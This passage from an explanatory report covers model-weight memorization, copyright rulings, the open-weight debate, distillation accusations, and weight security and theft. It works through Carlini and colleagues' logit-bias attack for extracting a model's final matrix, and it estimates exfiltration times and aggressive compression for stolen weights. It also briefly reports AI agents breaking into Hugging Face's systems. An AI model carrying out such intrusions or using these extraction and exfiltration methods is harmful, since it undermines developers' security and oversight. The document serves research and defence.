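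If a trained model gives the correct token a probability of ½, identifying the token takes one more bit instead of 11, so the model has memorized the other 10. The researchers added up the memorized bits over all the data. As they trained a model on larger datasets, the total rose and then leveled off. A model with 6.86 million parameters reached about 25.1 million bits, or 3.65 bits per parameter, which equals the full content of about 35,700 sequences. GPT-style models averaged about 3.6 bits per parameter. Storing each weight in 4 bytes instead of 2 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83, so most of the extra bits held no additional data.

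If the figure of 3.6 bits per parameter also applies to Llama 3.1 70B, that model could memorize up to 252 billion bits, or 31.5 gigabytes. Meta trained it on about 15 trillion tokens, so its capacity is about a sixtieth of a bit per token. The model can't have memorized more than a tiny part of its training data, but it has ample room for a few hundred books. English text contains roughly one bit of information per character, so *Harry Potter*, with about 440,000 characters, would take up less than two millionths of the capacity.

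This calculation is rough because Llama 3.1 70B is thousands of times larger than the models in the random-data experiment, and because other methods give different figures. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measured about 2 bits of factual knowledge per parameter, which fell to 0.7 when the researchers rounded the weights to four bits. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) got about 0.8 in an experiment with random labels. Even 0.7 bits per parameter would leave room for many novels.

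Morris and colleagues also trained models on carefully deduplicated real text. When the training set was large enough, the models reproduced passages from it no more often than passages outside it. A text that appears only once among trillions of tokens therefore probably cannot be extracted, which fits the low average for Books3.

### Two courts on whether weights contain copies

In November 2025, courts in Munich and London reached apparently opposite conclusions about whether a model's weights contain copies of its training data.

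The Munich case concerned song lyrics by nine well-known German writers. GEMA, the organization that manages their rights, argued that OpenAI's models had memorized the lyrics and could reproduce them almost word for word. According to The Decoder, OpenAI replied that its models learn general patterns and do not store particular texts. On 11 November, Munich Regional Court I ruled largely for GEMA. The court found the lyrics "reproducibly fixed in the models" and considered the details of how memorization works irrelevant (translation by Taylor Wessing, 2025).

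German law allows some copying for text and data mining, the automated analysis of large collections. *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA's claim against OpenAI* (Meese, 2025) explains that the court applied this exception to copies made while preparing the training data, but not to memorization in the model. OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, and MME (2026) notes that the case could reach the Court of Justice of the European Union. The case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* still listed the case as pending at the Munich Higher Regional Court in September 2026.

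A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London decided a case about Stable Diffusion, an image generator from Stability AI. Getty Images, a photo agency, had complained that Stability used Getty's pictures for training. Getty dropped that claim during the trial because the evidence indicated that the training took place outside the United Kingdom, as Mondaq's *Getty Images vs. Stability AI* explains. The court still had to decide whether Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the country by distributing the model there.

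In *Getty Images v Stability AI*, Getty argued that the weights could be an infringing copy without containing any of its pictures, because making the weights in the United Kingdom would have broken the law. The judge rejected this, reasoning that "an infringing copy must be a copy" (Sookman, 2025), and found that the weights had never contained or stored one (Adde, 2026). She gave Getty permission to appeal in December 2025 (The IPKat, *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*). The Court of Appeal was due to hear the case in the week of 9 November 2026.

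The two rulings conflict less than they seem to. Slaughter and May point out that Getty never argued that Stable Diffusion contained copies of its pictures, whereas GEMA had shown that OpenAI's models could reproduce the lyrics. Cooper and colleagues' results suggest that both courts could be right about the facts before them. The same model can contain nearly all of one book and almost none of another, so a court can only tell whether a model contains a particular work by testing for it.

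The outcome matters most for models that people can download. Taylor Wessing (2026) notes that a victory for Getty might apply only to the downloadable version of Stable Diffusion, because the weights of the web version stay on servers abroad. Cooper and colleagues write that in the United States, developers who distribute their weights might find it harder to defend memorized text as fair use. A million downloads of Llama 3.1 70B could count as a million copies of *Harry Potter*, and damages can reach $150,000 for each infringed work. A court could order the developer to stop distributing the model but would have no practical way to recover the copies already downloaded. Cooper and colleagues see no good policy reason to treat open models more harshly than closed ones, but they also oppose giving all open models blanket protection.

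### What open weights are good for

The lack of supervision that worries critics also protects the privacy of legitimate users. A law firm or hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending confidential documents to another company. Running the model itself also means it doesn't depend on a supplier that might raise prices or close its service.

Outsiders can examine an open model in ways a hosted service doesn't allow. Cooper and colleagues measured memorization that Meta had not disclosed, and the Financial Times tested safeguards without asking either company for access. Rambhatla, whose study found serious weaknesses in open models, still calls such models "essential to AI research and accountability".

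Open models can help with defence too. In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face's systems, leaving a record of more than 17,000 actions. The company wanted to use a language model to work out what had happened. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company first tried leading models through their developers' services. The services blocked its requests, which contained real attack commands, because their safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Fortune (2026) later identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

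Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own computers to help reconstruct the timeline and identify the stolen passwords and keys. This took hours instead of the usual days. None of the attacker's data or the stolen credentials left the company. Hugging Face recommends that other organizations prepare such a model before they need it, but says the episode is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

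This is good evidence that defenders sometimes need a model they control. However, an attacker could have downloaded the same file, and The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Z.ai had published no safety framework for it. Developers of hosted models could also meet part of the need by giving verified investigators less restricted access. OpenAI later acknowledged that its own models had carried out the attack, so the episode doesn't show that closed weights keep the public safe either.

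### The industry letter and Anthropic's reply

The release of Kimi K3 in July 2026 led some American officials to consider restricting Chinese open-weight models. Technology companies responded with an open letter dated 24 July, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026). The first version, preserved in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, had 25 signatories, including Meta, Microsoft and Hugging Face. Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026) reports that by 2 August the number had grown to 235 and OpenAI had signed. According to Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026), Anthropic was the only leading AI developer that declined to sign.

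The signatories argue that open weights let small companies and universities build on advanced models, increase competition and give customers control over their data. They concede that a developer loses control of the weights after release and that modified versions are hard to trace. But they argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and that more people looking for faults will find more of them. They consider it risky to rely on a few closed models, because one failure or break-in could affect many users. They ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions" and to tie protections to demonstrated harms.

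Anthropic published a reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, a few days later. He wrote that the company had never called for a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous capabilities are a public good. Banning American businesses from using them would achieve little, he argued, because the people likely to misuse them are not running legitimate American businesses. He proposed tighter controls on selling chips to China, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

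Amodei agreed with the signatories about access, competition and control. He disagreed that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop, or that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His main example was biology. He feared a capable model could help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while developing and distributing a defence would take years.

Both sides have money at stake. Shepard (2026) points out that wider use of open models would increase chip sales for companies like Nvidia. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and The Next Web notes that the company has a direct commercial grievance, since the White House has accused Moonshot of using an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3.

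The signatories' argument about defenders is strongest for computer security. Hugging Face could use an open model within hours, and a company that finds a fault in its software can often repair it within days. But faster analysis wouldn't shorten the years needed to vaccinate a population. The balance between attack and defence depends on the field, so a general claim that openness favours one side is probably wrong.

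The two sides also disagree about timing: the signatories support evaluation but want restrictions to follow demonstrated harm, whereas Amodei wants tests before release. He has the better argument when the weights are open, because a developer can end an unnecessary delay but can't undo a release. The tests should cover versions of the model with the safeguards removed, because such versions may appear soon after release.

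## Copying a model through its public interface

Even when a developer keeps a model's weights private, the outputs it sends to customers contain information about those weights. In 2024, researchers used such outputs to reconstruct an entire weight matrix from each of two commercial models. Distillation, a far more common method, trains a new model on the outputs to copy the original model's behaviour without recovering any of its weights.

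### Why logits reveal the last matrix

Programs use a hosted model through an API (application programming interface), which accepts text and returns text, sometimes with the probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, showed how to recover a model's unembedding matrix from such an API. The model multiplies this matrix, W, by the final residual stream, h, to get its logits:

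logits = W·h

W has one row for each token in the vocabulary and one column for each number in h. The length of h, called the hidden size, is usually much smaller than the vocabulary. Llama-7B has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and a hidden size of 4,096. It produces 32,000 logits for every prompt but computes them all from the same 4,096 numbers, so the logits can't vary independently.

A model with a vocabulary of five tokens and a hidden size of 2 shows the effect:

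| Token | Row of W | Logit for prompt 1, h = (1, 2) | Logit for prompt 2, h = (2, 1) | Logit for prompt 3, h = (4, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | (0, 1) | 2 | 1 | −1 |
| C | (1, 1) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | (2, −1) | 0 | 3 | 9 |
| E | (−1, 3) | 5 | 1 | −7 |

Suppose an attacker sees the logits but neither W nor h. Every logit for prompt 3 is −2 times the logit for prompt 1 plus 3 times the logit for prompt 2. For token E, that is −2 × 5 + 3 × 1 = −7. Five unrelated numbers would almost never fit such a formula. The logits for any further prompt are also a combination of those for prompts 1 and 2, so the attacker can conclude that the hidden size is 2. A larger vocabulary would give each prompt more logits, but every prompt's list of logits would still be a combination of the same two lists.

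With a real model, the attacker collects logits for more prompts than the hidden size and counts the independent directions among them. Rounding keeps the logits from fitting exactly into that number of directions, so Carlini and colleagues calculated the singular values, the stretching factors that Muon equalizes, and looked for the point where they suddenly drop. For five of the six open models they tested, the result was within one of the true hidden size. For the sixth, GPT-2 Small, it was 757 instead of 768, because that model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

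The attacker can also recover W, up to an unknown linear change. In the example, the logits for the first two prompts form a matrix with the rows (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3), (0, 3) and (5, 1). This matrix is W multiplied by a 2 × 2 matrix of the two hidden vectors. The change preserves relations between tokens, so row C is the sum of rows A and B in both versions. The individual numbers differ, and row A is (1, 0) in the model but (1, 2) in the copy. Further queries would not recover the original values because, as noted earlier, rotating the residual stream leaves a transformer's outputs unchanged.

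### What the attack cost and what it recovered

Commercial APIs did not return full lists of logits. OpenAI's returned the log-probabilities (the natural logarithms of the probabilities) of the five most likely tokens. It also let users add a number, called the logit bias, to the logits of chosen tokens, for example to favour or ban a word.

These two features were enough. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a term shared by all tokens, so two tokens' log-probabilities differ by the same amount as their logits. Suppose the API in the example shows only the two most likely tokens. For prompt 3 these are D and A, so E is hidden. If the attacker adds a bias of 20 to E, its logit rises from −7 to 13, and the API shows E with a log-probability of about −0.02 and D with about −4.02. E is 4 ahead of D with the bias, so without it E must be 16 behind, which matches the table (−7 − 9 = −16).

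With five visible tokens, each query can compare four tokens with the likeliest one. OpenAI gave Carlini and colleagues permission to try this on five of its models:

| Model | Hidden size | Cost of finding the hidden size | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | Withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
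| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | Withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed all five hidden sizes but asked the researchers not to publish those of the GPT-3.5 models. To keep the other models' weights secure, they recovered W only for ada and babbage, then deleted the data. The typical error per weight, after the best linear adjustment, was 0.0005 for ada and 0.0007 for babbage.

The attack could not recover the weights before the last matrix. In Llama-7B, the last matrix has 131 million weights, about 2% of the model. The earlier layers contain nonlinear steps, and Carlini and colleagues see no obvious way to extend the attack to them. Previous attacks had recovered small ReLU networks almost exactly by changing the inputs slightly and measuring how the outputs responded, but a language model's input consists of discrete tokens, which can't be changed by small amounts.

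The recovered matrix has no immediate practical use, though the hidden size gives a clue to a model's total size, which developers often keep secret. The attack matters mainly because it was the first to extract precise information about the weights of a commercial language model.

Carlini and colleagues warned the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to block the attack or make it more expensive. The researchers had suggested removing the logit bias, or refusing requests that combine it with log-probabilities, which would make the attack about ten times as expensive. Hiding the log-probabilities alone would not stop it. An attacker could raise a token's bias until the model outputs that token, then work out from the bias required how far its logit had been below the highest one. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per logit, compared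 with 0.25 when log-probabilities were available.

Another defence disguises the hidden size by adding extra columns to W and feeding them random noise. The team used it to make GPT-2 Small appear to have a hidden size of 1,024.

### How distillation works

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate the outputs of a teacher model. The distiller sends prompts to the teacher, saves the responses and trains the student on them, as in ordinary fine-tuning. Stanford's Alpaca was an early example.

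The student learns more from each token if the distiller can see the teacher's full probabilities. The loss then becomes

loss = −sum of (teacher's probability × ln(student's probability)) over all tokens

and the slope at each logit is the student's probability minus the teacher's. Suppose the text so far is "The soup is" and the vocabulary has only three tokens:

| Token | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Slope if the teacher wrote "hot" | Slope with full probabilities |
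|---|---|---|---|---|
| hot | 0.6 | 0.3 | −0.7 | −0.3 |
| cold | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.1 |
| loud | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

When the teacher returns only the answer "hot", the slope for "cold" is positive, so training makes "cold" less likely even though the teacher gives it a higher probability than the student does. When the teacher returns its full probabilities, a single response gives "cold" a negative slope, and training makes it more likely. If the teacher answered the same prompt many times without probabilities, the slopes from those answers would average to the ones in the last column, but the distiller would have to pay for every answer.

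Hiding log-probabilities therefore makes distillation harder, but some services can't hide their numerical outputs. An embedding model converts a text into a vector that search programs can compare with others, so its API has to return the whole vector. *Can't Hide Behind the API* (2024) describes "thief" models trained on texts and the vectors that OpenAI's and Cohere's embedding APIs returned for them. It also describes a single student trained on vectors from both companies' models.

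Written reasoning helps in a different way, by showing the student the steps that lead to an answer. Suppose the teacher is asked for 100 + 50 modulo 113, the kind of sum that the small addition network computed. If the teacher answers only "37", the student has to find a method that produces 37. If the teacher writes "100 + 50 = 150, and 150 − 113 = 37", the student can learn each step separately. This gives developers a reason to hide such reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) explains that Claude models now summarize their reasoning, which makes copied transcripts less useful for training.

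The student's weights don't become the teacher's, because the loss compares only the two models' outputs. Many pairs of weights made the two-weight network compute the same function, so a student trained on the outputs of one pair could easily end up with another. Student language models also often differ from their teachers in the number of layers and the shapes of their matrices, so the two sets of weights don't correspond one to one.

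A student can also reach the same answers by a different method from the teacher's, as the Clock and Pizza networks did. It may then match the teacher on the training prompts but fail on others. Carlini and colleagues distinguish copying for accuracy, which means performing as well as the original on some kind of task, from copying for fidelity, which means giving the same output for every input. Distillation of a language model usually aims for accuracy.

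### The accusations of 2026

Developers routinely use distillation to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over distilling another developer's model without permission. In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been targeted, according to Lawfare, and Google cited an attack of 100,000 queries. Anthropic said three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot, had carried out more than 16 million exchanges through 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In April, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, sent federal agencies a memo accusing mostly China-based actors of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

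The most detailed accusations came on 8 September, when the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory. It accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai of extracting billions of tokens from American models since 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", as Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) reports. CyberScoop quotes the agencies' claim that such campaigns "form the core—not merely a supplement" of these companies' development strategy. The agencies also alleged that the companies saved money by buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among developers.

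Anthropic published its own report two days later, with counts for five companies:

| Company | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude that Anthropic attributes to it |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | More than 151 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | More than 23 million |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | More than 12.1 million |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | More than 3.4 million |
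| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | More than 400,000 |

The periods differ, so the totals are not directly comparable. Per day, DeepSeek's count is more than three times Moonshot's.

According to Anthropic, Alibaba added a fixed instruction to each request that made Claude write out its reasoning before answering. Alibaba then allegedly used the transcripts to fine-tune its models, including Qwen 3.5, the same family as the small model that Astra repaired. The traffic peaked at nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 accounts.

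In a June letter to two senators, Anthropic had attributed only 28.8 million exchanges to Alibaba, made between 22 April and 5 June, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* (2026). If Anthropic counted the same way both times, at least 122 million of the 151 million exchanges took place after 5 June, and the daily rate more than tripled. Anthropic may also have linked more accounts to Alibaba in the meantime.

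Anthropic accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly forwarding some of their own customers' requests to Claude, returning Claude's answers as if their own models had written them, and keeping exchanges for training. In one ten-day period, Moonshot allegedly forwarded almost 300,000 requests, some of which contained confidential material such as passwords in use at Chinese companies. Xiaomi allegedly replayed its users' saved conversations through Claude to produce training data, but did not send Claude's answers to those users. Anthropic also says that SenseTime bought transcripts from data vendors, and that MiniMax used a shell company to set up a reselling service that collected transcripts.

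China's Commerce Ministry called the American claims groundless and threatened "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used them as a pretext to suppress Chinese companies. It described distillation as common practice, including among American companies. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai did not immediately respond to the Associated Press, whose story Broadband Breakfast published as *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The ministry's spokesperson also said the claims had no legal basis, according to Chen and Li's *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

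Alibaba hadn't replied to the same newspaper in June. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) instead quotes Tian Feng, who accused Anthropic of trying to "kick away the ladder" behind it. Tian is a former dean of the research institute at SenseTime, which is now among the accused companies.

Everything in the table remains an allegation. The counts and the attribution of accounts to particular companies both come from Anthropic's records. The attribution is harder to establish because the traffic passed through resellers and false identities. The three agencies support the general accusation, but they belong to a government competing with China over AI, so their advisory is not independent confirmation of Anthropic's figures. *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026), a Reuters report in The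 Straits Times, also presents the claims as Anthropic's allegations.

The Chinese reply that distillation is common is also incomplete, because it doesn't address the more serious claims about fake accounts, stolen payment cards and customers' data. Anthropic has a commercial interest in the dispute and faces lawsuits from music publishers who say it trained Claude on their lyrics without a licence. Anthropic defends that training as fair use.

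### How close a student comes to its teacher

Public evidence on how much the accused companies gained is weak. Kratsios wrote that the distillers can't replicate the full capabilities of American models but can produce similar ones to sell at a lower price, according to Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Anthropic reports that in its own experiments, distillation greatly improved student models at coding, reasoning and tool use, with fewer exchanges than the Chinese companies allegedly collected. It doesn't give scores for the student and teacher models, so outsiders can't tell how much of the gap between them the students closed.

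Comparing Chinese models with Claude on public tests wouldn't settle the question either. Moonshot, for example, also used pretraining and reinforcement learning, and nobody outside the company can separate the effect of that training from the effect of any text taken from Claude.

Alibaba's alleged copying involved 151 million exchanges. If they averaged 1,000 tokens each, they would total about 151 billion tokens. That would be almost 3,000 times as many fine-tuning examples as Alpaca had, but only about 1% as many tokens as K2's pretraining used. Distillation on this scale could save a company much of the work of creating good examples and discovering how to solve difficult tasks. It wouldn't replace pretraining, so the company would still need a capable model of its own to start from.

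US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent went further on the day of the advisory, saying that the Chinese "distill our models and they can never get ahead of us". Imitation alone is unlikely to make a student model better than its teacher, but the student can keep learning without one. Reinforcement learning rewards a correct solution whether or not the teacher would have found it. A company could use distillation to catch up and then improve its model by other means.

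Someone who stole the weights would get much more than a distiller does. The stolen model has every ability of the original, including any that no one has discovered by querying it, and needs no further training. The thief can examine and alter it as freely as people did with Llama, without the developer seeing. A distiller has to send millions of requests to the company, which may notice and close the accounts. But the thief has to run the model at its full size, while a distiller can choose a smaller student model that costs less to run.

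The two kinds of copy also differ in their safeguards. A stolen model still refuses dangerous requests until someone alters it, while a student learns to refuse only if its training includes examples of refusal. Anthropic warns that Claude's safeguards do not carry over to distilled models. It also reports that a student can gain dangerous biological or computer-security abilities from exchanges that contain little about those subjects, because better general reasoning helps with both. Anthropic hasn't published the experiments behind this claim, but the claim is plausible because a model with relevant knowledge from pretraining may lack only the skill to apply it.

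Keeping weights secret therefore gives limited protection to abilities that a company sells openly, since any customer can collect examples of them. It protects restricted abilities better, because a hosted model can refuse to demonstrate them. Anthropic says that researchers at Zhipu tried to distill the computer-security skills of its Fable model but gave up after the model's safeguards spoiled the results. They then switched to Claude Opus 4.6 and another American company's model because they judged those models' safeguards weaker. With Fable's weights, they could have tried to remove the safeguards instead.

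## Protecting weights from theft through security levels and export rules

Closed weights stay private only if nobody steals a copy of the file. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written for governments by a large group of experts, identified no confirmed, publicly documented theft of a model's weights as of December 2025. No theft of a leading developer's weights appears to have become public since then, although criminals accessed some customers' unfinished models in October 2026.

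### What is known about thefts

The best-known leaks began with people who had received the weights legitimately. The policy research organization RAND (2024) cites the 2023 Llama leak and a possible second case, a model from the French company Mistral that spread online in January 2024. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of a customer with early access. As far as is known, nobody broke into either developer's systems.

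Fireworks AI, an American company with more than 10,000 customers, runs and trains models for other businesses. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) describes two intrusions. In the first, which Fireworks discovered on 6 October 2026, a financially motivated criminal group stole billing information and secrets, the keys that programs use to log in to each other. In the second, attackers broke into a cloud provider on 23 October and used it to reach Fireworks' development machines the next day.

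Fireworks later found that the intruders had also reached "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited set of accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* (杨, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes the models as unfinished weights. These may have been adapted versions of open-weight models, since at least one customer, the software company Notion, used Fireworks to run such models. If so, they would be worth far less than the weights of a closed model like Claude.

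The criminals apparently wanted access to models more than the weights themselves. In an attack that investigators call LLMjacking, a thief steals a company's login keys for a language model and resells the access while the company pays the bill. Google's researchers saw fraudulent charges of more than $100,000 in a single day. Stolen keys are more convenient for such a thief than stolen weights because someone else supplies the chips that run the model.

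Fireworks' notices also show why an early denial is weak evidence. The company first reported no evidence of unauthorized access to customers' models, then revised that statement a month later, as TechRadar's *Uber data breach sees hackers steal license information on thousands of drivers* notes. In its July disclosure, Hugging Face likewise reported no evidence of tampering with public models while it was still working out what data the intruders had reached.

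A theft of weights could easily go unreported. The thief leaves the original file in place, so the developer may not notice. A government that stole weights would have good reason to use them quietly, and a company that discovered a theft might not want customers and investors to know. For *AI Security Priorities*, Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) asked more than 20 leaders in industry, government and research what would most improve AI security. Better sharing of incident reports came second in importance, which suggests that specialists don't think they hear about every incident.

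The accusations of distillation are some evidence that the accused companies did not have Claude's weights, because a company that already had them would have little reason to send Claude millions of requests through false accounts. But this argument applies only to those companies and the models they queried.

### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 framework gives developers and governments a common way to describe how well a company protects its weights. RAND wrote it with the head of Irregular, a security company, and interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies and 6 government specialists in information security.

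The framework lists 38 attack vectors, or ways to get at the weights, including stolen passwords, bribed employees and physical break-ins. The researchers included an attack if they found a successful real-world example, if most of the experts who commented on it expected one soon, or if several experts knew of cases that weren't public. The experts also estimated how feasible each attack would be for five classes of attacker. Their scores are rough averages of informed opinion, not measured success rates, and most experts commented on only a minority of the attacks.

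Each security level, from SL1 to SL5, should usually stop one class of attacker and all the weaker ones. The protections in this table are examples of what each level needs in addition to the levels below:

| Level | Strongest attacker it should stop | Attacker's budget | Example of a protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur | Up to $1,000 | Prompt software updates and a second login step |
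| SL2 | A professional looking for easy targets | Up to $10,000 | Encrypted storage, with access only for certain roles |
| SL3 | A criminal syndicate or an insider | Up to $1 million | Software that lets staff use the weights but not copy them |
| SL4 | An ordinary operation by a leading state | Up to $10 million | Chips that keep the weights encrypted while in use |
| SL5 | A top-priority operation by one of the most capable states | Up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network |

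The SL2 measures are also used to protect other kinds of confidential data. In a separate list of controls, RAND explains that role-based access prevents people without a suitable job from reaching the weights. The SL3 example relies on the fact that many employees need a model's answers but few need to read its file. A server can therefore accept prompts and return text without offering any command that downloads the weights.

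A developer can't protect its know-how the way it protects its weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) points out that weights can sit on a few secured servers, whereas ideas for training better models are spread over code, documents, conversations and people's memories. A developer could lock up its weights and still lose its lead when an engineer describes a new method at a conference. A thief who has the weights can also work out some of the methods behind them.

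A company may not be able to reach the highest security levels alone. SecurityWeek summarizes RAND's view that current methods probably can't secure complex future models that have to interact with the internet. A commercial model needs to be online nearly all the time, which makes it hard to isolate.

RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, published in August 2026, is a detailed plan for the middle level. It sets out 262 controls against 31 attack vectors that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the controls from Special Publication 800-53, a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, so many security teams will recognize them. Companies can introduce the controls in stages, and RAND estimates that introducing them all would take 6 to 12 months.

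That schedule makes it harder for a well-funded developer to argue that SL3 is impractical. But SL3 protects against organized crime and insiders, and a developer that reached it would still be exposed to a determined government. American agencies accuse Chinese companies of copying models and say their government is probably aware of it, so developers of the most capable models have reason to treat SL3 as an intermediate step.

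### What developers have promised

Anthropic applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) standard for the first time in May 2025, with Claude Opus 4. Its announcement, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, mentions more than 100 security controls. One is two-party authorization, under which an employee needs a second person's approval to access the weights. Another allows only approved programs to run on employees' computers, so malware that someone opens by mistake shouldn't start.

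Anthropic also limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold its weights. A weight file is much larger than ordinary traffic, so an intruder who copies it at full speed causes an unusual flow of data that the security systems can block, and one who copies it slowly has to remain undetected for longer. Anthropic called these limits preliminary in 2025 and expected to tighten them until it would be very difficult to steal a model before anyone noticed.

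ASL-3 is comparable to RAND's SL3 but makes a larger exception for insiders. It covers theft by criminal groups, corporate spies and ordinary employees, but not by governments that specifically target Anthropic or by sophisticated insiders, such as an employee with unusual access who plans the theft carefully.

Google DeepMind uses RAND's levels. The 2025 versions of its *Frontier Safety Framework* recommend about SL2 for a model that could give substantial help with biological or other mass-casualty weapons. They recommend about SL3 for a model that could greatly accelerate AI research and SL4 for one that could fully automate that research. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* of April 2025 instead requires its own "High" standard of security for models whose capabilities OpenAI rates as high.

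In each of these policies, the company sets its own trigger and its own test of whether the security is good enough, and it can revise both. The Google framework has the advantage that outsiders can compare its target with a published list of attackers and protections. But a target of SL3 doesn't show that a company has reached it, and only an inspection by someone with access to the company's systems could establish that.

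### How long a copy takes to leave

Suppose an intruder has reached a server with the 2 TB file of a trillion-weight model, and the network lets data out at 1 megabyte (MB) per second. The time needed is

2,000,000 MB ÷ 1 MB per second = 2,000,000 seconds ≈ 23 days

A smaller file takes proportionally less time:

| Bits per weight | File size | Time at 1 MB per second |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 2 TB | 23 days |
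| 4 | 500 gigabytes (GB) | 5.8 days |
| 1 (16-fold compression) | 125 GB | 1.4 days |
| 0.1 (160-fold compression) | 12.5 GB | 3.5 hours |

The case in the second row requires no special skill from the intruder. Developers often run their own models with 4-bit weights, so the intruder may find a file that is already a quarter of the original size. A developer that bases its limits on the file with 2-byte weights would overestimate how much time it has.

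The extra time helps the defender only if someone is likely to notice the copying. If the chance of detection on any one day is p, the chance that the intruder finishes a copy that takes T days is (1 − p)^T. With p = 5%, a copy that takes 23 days succeeds about 31% of the time, and one that takes 1.4 days succeeds about 93% of the time. With p = 0.1%, both succeed at least 97% of the time, so slowing the connection adds little protection. Good monitoring is also much less useful if copying takes only a day or two. The calculation assumes the same daily chance of detection at any copying speed, although faster copying would probably attract more attention.

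A developer cannot set the limit below the amount of data its customers receive. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) estimates that ten pages of text a day come to 30 kilobytes per user. With 100 million daily users, the service sends out 3 terabytes of text a day, more than the whole weight file. A limit on the service's total traffic would therefore give little protection.

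A limit on each server is more useful. If 1,000 servers share the 3 TB equally, each needs to send only 3 GB a day. At that rate, a 2 TB file would take 667 days to leave through one server, and a 125 GB file would take 42 days. An intruder who controlled many servers could divide the file among them, so the developer would also have to stop intruders from moving between servers.

The limits have to be much looser if a service also generates pictures and sound. By the same estimates, one generated image a day multiplies the data per user by about 50, and half an hour of audio a day adds far more. Brown and colleagues suggest separating the servers that hold the language model from the ones that assemble pictures, sound and text, so that the language model's servers could have a limit suitable for text.

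### How far a thief could compress a model

Ordinary quantization has to leave the model ready to run, but a thief can compress the weights until the model is badly damaged, then repair much of the damage with further training once the copy has arrived. Brown and colleagues tested how far this approach could shrink two of Alibaba's small open-weight models, Qwen2-1.5B and Qwen2-7B.

One form of quantization stores groups of weights together. A program builds a short list of typical groups and replaces each real group with the number of the nearest entry. If the list has 256 entries, one 8-bit number can stand for a group of eight weights, so the copy takes up one bit per weight plus the space for the list. The program can then store the remaining error in the same way to make the copy more precise.

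After compressing the models, the researchers trained them further, the smaller one on 1 billion tokens and the larger one on 50 million. They compared the results with AQLM, an existing compression method for models that have to run efficiently. The scores are percentages on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects, where guessing gives about 25%:

| Model | Bits per weight | Reduction in size | Score after retraining | Score with AQLM |
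|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-1.5B, original | 16 | None | 56.5 | – |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 2.03 | 8-fold | 55.5 | 50.7 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 1.15 | 14-fold | 54.9 | 23.5 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.58 | 28-fold | 48.4 | 24.1 |
| Qwen2-7B, original | 16 | None | 70.5 | – |
| Qwen2-7B | 3.01 | 5-fold | 65.5 | 65.6 |
| Qwen2-7B | 2.26 | 7-fold | 61.2 | 60.3 |
| Qwen2-7B | 1.52 | 11-fold | 48.5 | 34.0 |

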